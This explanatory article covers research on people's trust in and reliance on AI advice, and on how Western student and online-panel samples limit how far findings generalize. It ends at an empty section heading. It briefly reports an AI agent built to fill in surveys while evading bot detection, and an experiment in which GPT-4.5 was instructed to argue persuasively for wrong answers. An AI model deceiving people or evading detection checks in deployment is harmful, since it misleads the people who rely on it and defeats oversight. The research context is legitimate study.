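# WEIRD samples and how far findings on trust in AI generalize

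## What trust-calibration experiments measure

People increasingly make decisions with advice from artificial intelligence (AI), such as a doctor who reads a scan alongside a program's diagnosis or a shopper who asks a chatbot whether a used car is fairly priced. Some of the advice is wrong, and people seldom know which part. Research on trust in AI examines when people accept too much of this advice, when they reject too much, and whether a different design or training helps. Most participants in these experiments have come from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, and many of them take studies for pay on websites. It is therefore uncertain how far the findings apply to everyone else who uses AI.

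In this research, trust is an attitude, a person's expectation that an AI system will help them when they depend on it. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) takes the definition from older work on automated machinery, which tied trust to situations where a person faces uncertainty and has something to lose. The paper also distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, so a person can trust an untrustworthy system or distrust a trustworthy one.

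Reliance is what a person does with advice, whether that is following, adjusting or rejecting it. A driver trusts her navigation app if she believes it gives good directions, and she relies on it when she takes the exit it suggests. If she is late and lost, she may rely on an app she doesn't trust much. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance once time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence affects the decision. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire answers about relying on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they took its recommendations (r = 0.43). The answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, so questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing reliance directly.

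Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system, or reliance on it, matches the system's reliability. For example, suppose a bus app is right nine days in ten. A commuter who plans by it on ordinary mornings but leaves early on the day of a flight is close to calibrated.

Calibration can fail in two directions. Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, as when a driver follows an app onto a flooded road. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right, as when someone dismisses a bank's accurate fraud warning and sends the money. Two other terms describe tendencies that can lead to these errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. For example, a writer might accept every spell-checker change unread and send a letter with the recipient's name replaced by another word. Automation bias differs from over-reliance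 because it can be present even when the machine is right. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgment over an algorithm that does at least as well, as when a traveller asks a hotel clerk how long a drive will take even though the app's estimates have been just as good.

Much of the research is about changing how people respond to a system. Trust repair is what a system says or does after an error to restore trust, such as an apology, denial, explanation or promise. A shopping assistant that recommended the wrong charger might apologize and explain that it had misread the model number. A calibration intervention is a design feature, warning or training meant to match people's reliance on a system to its reliability. For example, a translation app might underline the phrases most likely to be wrong. The two have different aims, and a skilful apology can restore trust in a system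 that is too unreliable to justify it.

### The standard experiment

A typical experiment begins with a question that has a known answer, such as whether a hotel review is genuine. The participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and then keeps or changes the answer. Only the researchers know when the advice is wrong. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), for example, the AI's message appeared gradually on the screen, and participants then saw the question again with their first choice filled in, to confirm or change. Researchers repeat this over a series of cases and often add a questionnaire about trust. To test a warning or an explanation, they randomly assign participants to a version with or without it and compare the groups.

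Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. In 20 of them, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. Four showed the advice from the start, some alongside an answer-first version. Asking for a first answer lets researchers see what the advice changed. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that it also makes the situation a little artificial, because many real decisions never begin with an independent human judgment, and people may cling to an answer simply because they have already given it.

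### Counting the errors

With the answers in hand, the arithmetic is short:

- over-reliance rate = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice
- under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explanations in AI-assisted decisions, many studies report the same information using the complementary rates, which are the share of right advice people follow and the share of wrong advice they ignore.

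Suppose a user works through 100 cases with two possible answers each, and the AI is right in 80 of them. The user follows 72 of the 80 right recommendations and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Because there are only two options, a user who rejects a wrong recommendation gives the right answer. Now suppose a warning about AI mistakes makes the user more cautious.

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
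|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 72 | 60 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 14 | 8 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 6 | 12 |
| Over-reliance rate | 70% | 40% |
| Under-reliance rate | 10% | 25% |
| Correct final answers | 72 + 6 = 78 | 60 + 12 = 72 |

The warning prevented six errors on the bad advice but caused twelve on the good advice, which was four times as common, so the user now gets six more cases wrong. A researcher who looked only at over-reliance would call the warning a success. With an AI this accurate, a 7.5-point rise in under-reliance is enough to cancel the six correct answers gained from a 30-point fall in over-reliance.

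Lowering trust therefore does not necessarily calibrate it. The unwarned user followed the AI in 86 cases out of 100, 6 too many for a system that is right in 80. The warned user followed it in 68, which is 12 too few. Visser and colleagues argue more generally that lower trust makes over-reliance less likely by reducing reliance across the board, but people need a reason to hold back in the particular cases where the AI is wrong.

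The warning did do some good, though, and a benchmark from Schoeffer and colleagues brings it out. They calculate how many correct answers to expect from someone who cannot tell good advice from bad and follows a given share of it blindly:

expected accuracy = (share followed × AI accuracy) + (share rejected × AI error rate)

Following 86 recommendations at random would yield about 72 correct answers, and following 68 would yield about 61. The unwarned user got six more than the first figure, and the warned user got eleven more than the second. So the warned user was better at choosing which recommendations to reject, but rejected too many. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally makes the same distinction between how likely a person is to follow the AI and how well that person tells one case from another. Which result matters more depends on the stakes.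 Where following one bad recommendation could kill someone, following six fewer may justify twelve more ordinary mistakes.

Similar trade-offs appear in real experiments. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommended an answer with one that played devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge used-car prices with AI advice that was right 75% of the time, and showed some of them the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. Those participants followed right advice more often (74.7% against 69.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%).

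A person who independently reaches the same answer as the AI appears to be following it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) excludes such cases from its measure of appropriate reliance because they don't clearly show reliance. Suppose the unwarned user had already found the right answer alone in 60 of the 80 cases where the AI was right, and switched to the AI's answer in 12 of the other 20. The plain rate of following right advice is 72 out of 80, or 90%, but among the cases where the advice could have corrected a mistake, it is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Researchers call this second rate relative AI reliance. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who was right at first keeps that answer despite wrong advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten report relative AI reliance and nine report relative self-reliance. Two experiments can therefore report quite different figures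 for much the same behaviour, which matters when comparing experiments from different countries.

### A current example

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used a conversation instead of the usual one-line recommendation. In the third of their four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then revisited five of the questions with an AI advisor. Some chatted with it for up to five minutes per question, while others received only a hint naming an answer. The chat advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn, instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned.

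Over the first four questions, the advisor established a track record by answering correctly every time for some participants and incorrectly every time for others. Half of the participants learned the correct answer after each round. For the fifth question, the researchers chose one that the participant had already answered correctly and with high confidence (95% on average). The advisor then argued for the wrong answer, so participants who switched to it were over-relying on the advisor.

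Among participants who chatted with the advisor and received feedback on its accuracy, 67% gave up their correct answer when the advisor had been right before, compared with 21% when it had been wrong before. Without feedback, the advisor's track record made no detectable difference. In that condition, 38% gave way to the previously accurate advisor and 48% to the one that had been wrong four times in a row, a gap small enough to be chance.

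The 67% is also troubling, because these participants had correctly learned that their advisor was good, and this left them vulnerable when it failed. Feedback on past answers calibrates people's trust in a system as a whole, but they can't tell from it whether the next answer is wrong. In some respects, judging advice was also harder in the experiment than in ordinary life, because the advisor misled participants on purpose, they earned nothing for being right, and everything happened in one sitting.

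The first experiment illustrates how trust and reliance can differ. Participants who had received feedback on four wrong answers in a row rated the advisor's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still took its advice on the final question, which they felt unsure about.

The participants in the first three experiments were all psychology undergraduates at one American university. The third experiment's final sample was 420 students, 342 of them women, with an average age of 21. For the fourth, Jones and colleagues used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to recruit adults in the United States who spoke English as their first language. Feedback helped people calibrate in both groups. The researchers did not run a version without feedback on Prolific, so the more worrying result, that a consistently wrong advisor persuades as well as a consistently right one,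 comes only from the students. The participants are meant to represent adults in general who consult AI assistants about things they do not know. The experiments do not show whether people of a different age, schooling, country or language would behave the same way.

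## Western, educated, online: what the sample labels mean

*The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) coined the acronym WEIRD for samples like these. It cited a count showing that 96% of samples in leading psychology journals came from Western industrialized countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population.

An imbalance like that is harmless if people everywhere respond alike. It is also fairly harmless if Westerners are near the middle of the human range, because a finding about them will then be roughly right for most other people. Henrich and colleagues argued that psychologists could not assume either. They reviewed experiments on topics from eyesight to fairness and moral reasoning, and found that results often differed between populations, with Westerners frequently at one end of the range.

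The review made four comparisons, each within a narrower group than the last:

- People in small-scale traditional societies were less prone than people in industrialized ones to a visual illusion in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal.
- In a game where players pay into a common pot and can punish one another, Westerners punished people who paid in too little. Players in some other industrialized countries also punished the generous.
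- In a survey of six Western countries, only Americans preferred a choice of 50 ice-cream flavours to a choice of 10.
- When Americans could share a sum of money with a stranger however they liked, first-year students gave away 32% on average and adults in Missouri gave 47%.

The gap between students and other adults matters here because the most worrying result from Jones and colleagues, on how persuasive a consistently wrong advisor can be, came only from students. Students can also react more strongly to experimental changes. Hiding players' choices from the researchers affected students' generosity far more than other adults', and it had no effect in some adult populations outside the United States. So both people's starting behaviour and the effect of an intervention can depend on who takes part.

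Henrich and colleagues also found many similarities between groups. The same five broad personality traits appeared in most of 51 countries, and in a review of more than 7,000 studies, students and other adults gave similar results for about half of the phenomena. Henrich and colleagues did not examine trust in machines. Their argument is therefore a reason to test findings about such trust elsewhere, but it does not predict the results.

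In *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, Baumard and Sperber (2010) replied that some of the differences may come from how people understand the experiment. They gave the example of economic games, where players in different places may behave differently because they take the game to be a different kind of situation. The same could happen in experiments with AI advice. One participant may follow the advice because she thinks the researchers want to know whether she can use the software, while another may ignore it because he thinks they are testing his own knowledge. If the first interpretation were more common in Brazil and the second in Germany, researchers could mistake the result for a difference in trust.

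### Differences of degree

Ghai (2021), in *It's time to reimagine sample diversity and retire the WEIRD dichotomy*, objects that the world's population does not split neatly into two groups. "Non-WEIRD" covers both a software engineer in Seoul and a herder in Mali, though the engineer may have more in common with a colleague in Toronto than with the herder. Likewise, "WEIRD" covers both a Norwegian professor and an American who left school at sixteen. The objection applies more to later uses of the label than to the original paper, in which Henrich and colleagues warned against reading their four comparisons as a single scale. Two of those comparisons are between groups of Westerners.

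A more precise approach is to measure how far apart two countries are. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, borrowed a statistic that biologists use to compare the genes of two populations, and applied it to answers to survey questions. For a single question, it works like this:

cultural distance = (disagreement in both countries combined − disagreement within each country) ÷ disagreement in both countries combined

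Disagreement here is the chance that two people picked at random give different answers. Suppose two-thirds of people in one country say that religion matters to them, and one-third say so in another country of the same size. Two people from the same country will disagree 44.4% of the time (2 × 2/3 × 1/3). The combined population is evenly split, so two people picked from it will disagree 50% of the time. The distance between the countries is (50 − 44.4) ÷ 50, or about 0.11. It would be 0 if both countries had the same split, and 1 if everyone in one country said yes and everyone in the other said no.

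Muthukrishna and colleagues averaged this over many questions about values, beliefs and habits in the World Values Survey. The survey covered nationally representative samples in 80 countries between 2005 and 2014.

| Country | Cultural distance from the United States |
|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 |
| Germany | 0.080 |
| India | 0.093 |
| Sweden | 0.115 |
| Norway | 0.124 |
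| Nigeria | 0.130 |
| China | 0.150 |
| Pakistan | 0.178 |
| Egypt | 0.234 |

By this measure India is closer to the United States than Norway is, although a two-way label would group Norway, not India, with the United States. Two countries can also be about equally far from the United States and very different from each other. Sweden and Colombia are 0.115 and 0.102 from the United States, but 0.261 from each other. The average distance between regions is 0.01 within the United States and 0.11 within India, which is slightly more than the distance between India as a whole and the United States. A sample from one Indian city is therefore a weaker guide to India than a sample from one American city is to the United States.

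For research on trust in AI, these figures are most useful for deciding where to repeat an experiment. The survey asked about topics such as family, religion and politics, and its interviews ended years before chatbots became common. Pakistan's large distance is a reason to test a finding there, but it doesn't show whether Pakistanis would follow AI advice more or less than Americans do. Muthukrishna and colleagues are also cautious about the idea that Americans are outliers. Distance from the United States predicts many of the differences psychologists have recorded, far more than distance from China does. That may be because Americans really are unusual, or because mostly Western researchers chose to study the traits on which other people seemed unusual to them.

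Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs (2023), in *Psychology's Weird Problems*, argue that the narrow choice of participants is only one of four problems, and that psychology's theories, methods and institutions are just as Western. Theories tend to look for explanations inside the individual and to assume that findings should apply to everyone. Methods tend to resemble a school test, in which the researcher sets a problem and the participant solves it.

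In the standard trust experiment, a participant sits alone, answers questions that someone else chose, and gets advice from a single source. Outside the laboratory, a woman who wants to know whether a rash is serious might ask a chatbot, show the answer to her sister and then telephone a pharmacist. Many people in Lagos and London may use AI this way. Repeating the standard experiment in Lagos would bring in new people but would still miss this behaviour.

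Some evidence suggests that methods matter at least as much as samples. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* drew on 86 published studies of research itself and found that results varied more with study design and data analysis than with the population sampled. New samples are still useful, but to find out whether a result holds for other people, researchers have to keep the method the same while they change the people, and then vary the method separately.

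### How panel workers differ from users

Joining an online panel has little to do with the five WEIRD traits. Many people in rich Western democracies have never taken a paid study, and someone in Hyderabad may take several a day. A finding from American panel workers may therefore not apply to other Americans, even if it applies to panel workers everywhere.

Panel workers have far more practice with experiments than most people. According to *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* (2018), workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, often complete dozens of academic surveys in a week. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the records of 408 workers on Prolific, who had completed 712,930 study submissions in a little over three years. The average was about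 1,750 each, though the busiest workers raise that figure. Someone with this much practice may suspect that an AI advisor in an experiment is wrong on purpose, which a person asking a chatbot about a tax form has no reason to suspect.

Sanches de Oliveira and Baggs report that MTurk workers are younger and more educated than the general population, and less likely to be religious or fully employed. Online survey workers are also familiar with technology. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in the United States, Britain and Canada, and about 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly. People like this may already know that AI makes mistakes, so a warning about its errors could have less effect on them than on someone who has never seen a chatbot get something wrong.

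Pay and stakes also differ. The MTurk experiments in *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*, which ran in 2015, paid a dollar for five to ten minutes. Workers paid a fixed sum per study earn more per hour by finishing quickly, and checking an AI's advice takes time. If the advice is wrong, they usually lose nothing or a small bonus, while a tenant who relies on a chatbot to interpret an eviction notice could lose her home. Panel workers may therefore check less than she would, so experiments may overstate how readily people follow bad advice when it matters. But a frightened tenant with nobody else to ask might follow it more readily than the workers do, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

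### Do panels give the right answers?

A study of panel workers can measure an effect correctly even if the workers differ from the public. Suppose they follow AI advice 80% of the time and the public follows it 60% of the time, and a warning lowers both figures by ten percentage points. A panel study would overestimate how much the public relies on AI but correctly estimate the effect of the warning.

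Researchers have tested whether MTurk results hold in the wider population by running the same experiment on MTurk and on a probability sample, which a survey organization picks at random from a whole population instead of waiting for volunteers. *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* compares 40 effects from 12 such pairs of experiments. The effect sizes correlated at 0.85, and no pair had statistically significant effects in opposite directions.

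Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, examined 27 pairs of studies group by group, comparing men with men, over-60s with over-60s and so on. The data included 69,599 observations, according to the paper's *Errata*. The effects on MTurk and in the national sample differed significantly in 59 of 393 comparisons, or 15%, where chance alone would produce about 5%. None of the significant effects pointed in opposite directions. Coppock and colleagues concluded that these treatments had much the same effect on nearly everyone, so it mattered little who took part.

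This is good evidence against dismissing a study just because its participants came from a panel, but it is weaker evidence about trust in AI, because everyone in those studies lived in the United States and most of the experiments tested whether a text changed people's social or political attitudes. Another team compared MTurk with a commercial panel using treatments they expected to affect some groups more than others, and the correlation was only 0.41. Experience with AI could well affect how people respond to a treatment, since a person who has used chatbots for years has had many chances to learn when they fail.

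Most of the national samples came from a standing panel. An American survey firm had recruited its members at random and then invited them to one study after another. The comparison therefore shows that it makes little difference whether people volunteer for a panel or a firm recruits them. It is weaker evidence on whether taking many studies changes people, because both groups had practice.

### When an AI answers for the participant

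Those comparisons also date from before participants could ask a chatbot for the answers. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a professor of government at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that completed surveys as convincingly as a person and evaded detection, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Westwood called the threat to online surveys potentially existential. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that this claim overstates the problem and conflates different risks. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have a stake in the question, but independent data give their argument some support.

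The best data come from Sehgal and colleagues, who matched workers' donated ChatGPT histories to the times when they were taking studies on Prolific. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of submissions, and the researchers detected no increase since late 2022. Most of the workers (68%) had used it on a study at least once, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate could be higher, because three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services that the researchers could not observe. The rate across Prolific as a whole could be lower, because everyone in this group used ChatGPT at least weekly.

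Other platforms may be much worse. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave a short survey about drones to Americans on two platforms in the summer of 2025 and recorded their typing, copying and pasting. They suspected AI-written answers from fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on MTurk. The groups were small, about 50 people each in the basic version, and the researchers could not confirm their suspicions. Still, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the favourable results from MTurk in 2015 may not apply to MTurk now.

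Published estimates of AI use differ partly because they count different things. Xu and Malkin cite a survey in which 34% of participants admitted using AI, while the 1% from Sehgal and colleagues is a share of submissions. People are also more tempted to use AI for written answers than for some other tasks. Still, about half of the AI-assisted submissions on Prolific included multiple-choice answers, ratings or other short responses, which the platform's AI detector doesn't check.

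Outside help is a particular problem in research on trust in AI because a participant who secretly asks ChatGPT has a second AI advisor that the researchers don't know about. If ChatGPT gives her the right answer and she rejects the experiment's wrong advice, she will appear to have good judgment about AI when she has only trusted a different AI. Heavy ChatGPT users were also more likely to get this help, so the affected answers come disproportionately from people who already rely on AI. At 1% of submissions, the distortion is small. One simulation that Sehgal and colleagues cite found that even 10% would shrink a typical effect only from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, though another found that AI help inflated the effect instead.

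Human fraud may be a bigger problem for comparisons between countries. The Association for Psychological Science reports that people buy and sell MTurk identification numbers on Facebook. Some respondents who looked like bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the money. A sample labeled American may therefore include people who have never been to the United States.

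### Four hard cases

The labels are easiest to judge when applied to particular people. The table compares four imaginary people with the usual participant in a trust experiment, a Western student or panel worker who answers general questions in a familiar language. The entries for schooling and language are guesses about what is likely, since individuals vary.

| | Country | Schooling | Language | Panel experience | Profession |
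|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian MTurk worker | Unusual | Usual | English, perhaps not her first language | Usual | Usual |
| Physician in Lahore | Unusual | Unusually long | English, perhaps not her first language | Unusual (none) | Unusual |
| Nigerian member of a survey panel | Unusual | Usual | English, perhaps not his first language | Usual | Usual |
| American who has never used a chatbot | Usual | Could be shorter | Usual | Unusual (little or none) | Could be anything |

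Researchers who want a non-Western sample can easily turn to Indian workers on MTurk, because most people on the platform live in the United States or India. Country is the only clear difference between these workers and the usual participants. They are unusual among Indians in their experience of taking studies, and probably in their schooling and comfort with English. If they respond to AI advice just as American MTurk workers do, Indians and Americans may be alike in this respect, or MTurk workers may be alike everywhere. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher would need Indians who don't take studies for a living.

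The physician in Lahore has the opposite problem, because she differs from the usual participant in almost everything. If she rejects more of an AI's diagnoses than American students do, it might be because she is Pakistani, but also because she knows medicine, has no practice with experiments, or is used to decisions that can kill someone. A fairer comparison would be with physicians in Chicago reading the same scans. Even then, she would represent Pakistani doctors, and her results would reveal little about how her patients treat medical advice from a chatbot.

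Readers may wrongly treat the Nigerian panel member as representative of his whole country. Nigeria's distance of 0.130 from the United States comes from a representative sample of Nigerians, and he may be much closer, since he has internet access and chose to join a panel. A survey firm can balance its panel by age, sex and region and still miss everyone who is offline. The American firm behind most of the national samples gave internet access to members who had none. Unless a study in Nigeria does something similar and offers versions in languages such as Hausa and Yoruba, it covers only Nigerians who are online and read English. Those may be the right people to ask if a company plans to offer an English-language chatbot there.

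The experiments may poorly describe an American who has never used a chatbot, even if she fits all five WEIRD criteria. This is partly because she lacks experience with panels, but mostly because she lacks experience with AI, which none of the table's columns record. She has never caught a chatbot inventing a fact, so she may believe the first one she uses, or she may have avoided them because she believes nothing they produce. Panels where most people use ChatGPT every week contain few people like her. An Indian MTurk worker who uses it daily could be closer to the usual participant in this respect than she is.

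## Who has taken part in the experiments

The best evidence on participants comes from audits, in which researchers go through every paper from a conference or on a topic and record who took part. None of the main audits covers only experiments on AI advice. They count different things, so a figure such as "73% Western" can mean more or less than it seems to.

### Two computing conferences

Linxen, Sturm and colleagues (2021), in *How WEIRD is CHI?*, reviewed all 3,269 papers from 2016 to 2020 at CHI, the leading conference on human–computer interaction (the study of how people use technology). They found 2,768 papers with human participants but could work out the participants' country in only 1,076. Those papers described 1,507 samples, of which 1,102 (73%) came from Western countries. The true share is probably higher, because authors seldom name the country when readers would assume it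 is the United States.

Some of the countries this count classes as non-Western are rich or educated. Japan, South Korea, Israel, Chile and Argentina together supplied about a fifth of the non-Western samples.

Linxen and colleagues also compared each country's samples with its population:

representation = share of samples ÷ share of world population

A value of 1 means that a country's share of the samples equals its share of the world's population. The United States had 33% of the samples and 4.25% of the world's people, so its value was 7.7. India's value was 0.21, so American samples were about 37 times as common as Indian ones relative to population. Finland, with 18 samples, had a value of 16.8. More than half the world's countries (102 of 195) had no samples.

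Between 2016 and 2020, the share of samples from non-Western countries rose from 16% to 30%, while the American share fell from 38% to 25%. But when Linxen and colleagues looked at some of the largest and most international papers, they found mostly surveys and logs of website activity, and very few experiments. Participants were also unusually well educated. In the papers that gave enough detail, about 70% were university students or graduates, and only 0.05% had no formal education.

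Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *WEIRD FAccTs*, applied the same method to FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI. Among 128 papers from 2018 to 2022, 84% had only Western participants and 63% had only American ones. The Western-only share at CHI is 76% when counted by paper instead of by sample.

The FAccT figure has little bearing on trust, however, because the "participants" in 90 of the 128 papers were records in ready-made datasets, such as American survey data on income. Germany ranks second among countries largely because 13 papers used the same file of German credit records. In at most 38 papers, the researchers interviewed or surveyed people themselves.

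Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024) found in *WEIRD ICWSM* that only 37% of papers at a conference on social media research used exclusively Western data. When a paper did not name a country, they assumed that its users were spread across the world like the platform's users in general, which makes the data look more international.

### Studies of explainable AI

*Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) is the audit closest to these experiments. Explainable AI systems give reasons for their output. For example, a bank's program might list the missed payments that led it to refuse a loan. Researchers often test such explanations as a way to calibrate trust. Peters and Carman suspected that people in different cultures prefer different kinds of explanation, and checked whether researchers had allowed for this.

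Reviewers searched three databases in July 2022 and found 206 papers, published in English since 2012, that had tested explanations on more than five people. They then recorded the participants' country or region.

Almost half the papers (99, or 48.1%) did not report where their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 87 (81.3%) had only WEIRD participants, 11 had a mixture and 9 had only non-WEIRD participants. The United States appeared in 53 papers, Britain in 13 and Germany in 12. China appeared in five, India in four and South Korea in one. One paper mentioned Africa without naming a country.

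The 81.3% applies only to papers that reported a location. At least 42% of all 206 papers tested only WEIRD people. If every paper that omitted the location also tested only WEIRD people, the figure would be 90%.

Researchers recruited participants through MTurk for 60 papers (29.1%), through Prolific for 19 (9.2%), and by conventional means for 93. Peters and Carman recommend Prolific over MTurk for greater diversity, citing earlier research that found that 80% of MTurk workers were in the United States. Changing platforms would make samples more diverse in nationality, but the participants would still be practised and paid.

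### Conclusions wider than the samples

A study of Americans is harmless if its conclusions are only about Americans. Peters and Carman therefore examined how broad the conclusions in the 107 papers were. They called a paper "restricted" if its claims were limited to the people tested or the group they came from, for example by the phrase "our participants" or the past tense. A single claim about users, people or humans in general made a paper "unrestricted".

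One paper that Peters and Carman list as an example concluded that humans often fail to trust an AI when they should and follow it when they should not. Peters and Carman would have accepted the sentence if it had described what "participants" had done.

By this standard, 75 of the 107 papers (70.1%) were unrestricted. The two researchers coded the papers separately and agreed on most of them. Two outsiders coded a quarter of the papers and mostly reached the same answers.

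The coding is therefore fairly consistent, but it depends heavily on grammar. "Users prefer short explanations" counts as unrestricted and "users preferred short explanations" as restricted, though an author might write either about the same 50 people. Peters and Carman reply that researchers revise their papers several times, so a broad claim that remains is probably deliberate. This argument is less convincing for claims about what people can do. One of their examples is a finding that non-experts can analyse a system's explanations, which is true if some non-experts can, wherever they live. Elsewhere, they themselves recommend "can" as a way to limit a claim.

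Peters and Carman call these broad claims hasty because the papers gave no reason to think that culture was irrelevant, though the claims may still be correct. Of the 206 papers, 193 never mentioned that culture might matter.

If researchers matched their claims to their samples, broad conclusions would be most common in papers with mixed samples. They were not:

| Participants | Papers | Papers with unrestricted conclusions | Share |
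|---|---|---|---|
| Only WEIRD | 87 | 63 | 72% |
| Mixed | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| Only non-WEIRD | 9 | 5 | 56% |

The differences could easily be due to chance, but the lower two rows contain so few papers that the comparison could also miss a real relationship. The number of countries made no clear difference either. Unrestricted conclusions appeared in 68% of the papers covering one country or region and 76% of those covering more.

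The most likely explanation is habit. Computing researchers commonly write about "users", and those who have never considered culture have no reason to write "American users" after testing only Americans, or to recruit in Brazil before writing about users in general. Literature reviews rarely corrected this habit. Of the 34 reviews that Peters and Carman read, 32 did not comment on WEIRD sampling and 28 generalized beyond the people studied.

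### Trust research and the place of China

Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2024), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, collected 1,156 articles that measured people's trust in AI and found that 80.5% had a corresponding author in a WEIRD country. A study run in Delhi by a researcher in Berlin would therefore count as German. The figure is still a rough guide to where participants came from, because researchers usually recruit in their own country. Among papers at the CHI conference where the participants' country was known, 81% studied people from a country where at least one author worked.

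A 2025 review in the journal *AI & Society* counted participants' countries instead, and the mix looks much less Western. The United States appears 146 times and China 121, followed by India with 50, Germany with 31 and South Korea with 30. Of the 626 appearances across all 62 countries, only about half are Western by Linxen and colleagues' definition.

| Region | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| East and Southeast Asia | 194 | 31.0% |
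| Europe | 157 | 25.1% |
| United States and Canada | 153 | 24.4% |
| South Asia | 62 | 9.9% |
| Middle East, including Turkey | 35 | 5.6% |
| Australia, New Zealand and Fiji | 12 | 1.9% |
| Africa | 7 | 1.1% |
| Latin America | 6 | 1.0% |

China's total is 17% below that of the United States and far above any European country's, so research on trust in AI is not almost entirely Western. The explainable-AI audit, in which China appeared only five times, probably differs for several reasons. It ended before the release of ChatGPT, the subject of 63 studies in the later review. Peters and Carman also acknowledge that they may have missed Chinese research because they searched only in English.

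The two reviews also cover different kinds of research. Much of the Asian work in the later review measures what people say they will do. Asia accounts for 86 of the 138 cases in which researchers linked trust to an intention to use AI. Researchers linked trust to following a recommendation in only seven cases, none of them recorded as Asian, though five have no region attached. Stating an intention is different from relying on advice, so this research covers trust in China much better than it covers reliance.

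Africa and Latin America are nearly absent on either measure. Together they have about a quarter of the world's people but 2% of the counts. Sub-Saharan Africa appears three times, twice for Lesotho and once for South Africa. Nigeria, Kenya, Ethiopia and Mexico do not appear.

Reviews of research on robots and other artificial agents show a similar gap. According to Peters and Carman, the CHI audit and *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023), an audit of human–robot interaction research, put the share of exclusively WEIRD studies at 73–75%. A more recent review, *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), covers studies of whether people lose trust in agents that look almost human. It lists 16 studies with American participants, 15 with European participants and 12 with Asian participants, including only two studies in China. It names no country in Africa or Latin America, although a few studies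 recruited internationally or without geographical limits.

Surveys can include people from more places than experiments do. Tampere University's *New study examines trust in artificial intelligence and its developers* describes a 2024 survey of 11,259 people in twelve countries on six continents. The survey is good evidence about attitudes in places where experiments are rarely run, but not about reliance on AI there.

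### What a count of countries leaves out

An audit can establish who took part in research, but not whether other people would have responded differently. Suppose every experiment on warnings had used only Americans and found that warnings reduce over-reliance by ten percentage points. An audit would find the same narrow sample whether warnings had that effect everywhere or only on Americans. Only an experiment with other people could distinguish the two cases.

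A sample from several countries can still cover a narrow range of people. *Who Thinks First?* (2026), an experiment on access to AI chatbots, recruited 398 participants through Prolific in Canada, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, and 97.5% of them had an undergraduate degree. An audit by country would correctly record the sample as mixed, but would not show that it includes almost nobody from the large majority of Indians and South Africans who never went to university.

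A mixed sample can also be too small for comparisons between countries. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) had 76 American and 73 Indian participants, an unusually even split. But the researchers divided them among four versions of the experiment, leaving about 19 people from each country in each version. With groups that small, the study could reliably detect only a very large difference between the countries.

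Many papers do not report the participant characteristics that may matter most. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that 61 did not report participants' ages, 65 did not report their gender, and 87 did not report how much they knew about AI. Experience with AI may change how people respond to its advice, and readers of those 87 studies cannot tell whether the participants resembled the people who will use the system in this respect.

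Participants also often lack professional knowledge. Raees and Papangelis observe that research on appropriate reliance depends heavily on lay participants and crowd workers, which limits what we can learn from it about the people who would use a specialist system. About a third of the studies they reviewed used a simulated AI. A study of Kenyan crowd workers judging a made-up diagnosis would widen the range of countries studied, but it would be poor evidence about Kenyan doctors' trust in AI.

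### Why the skew persists

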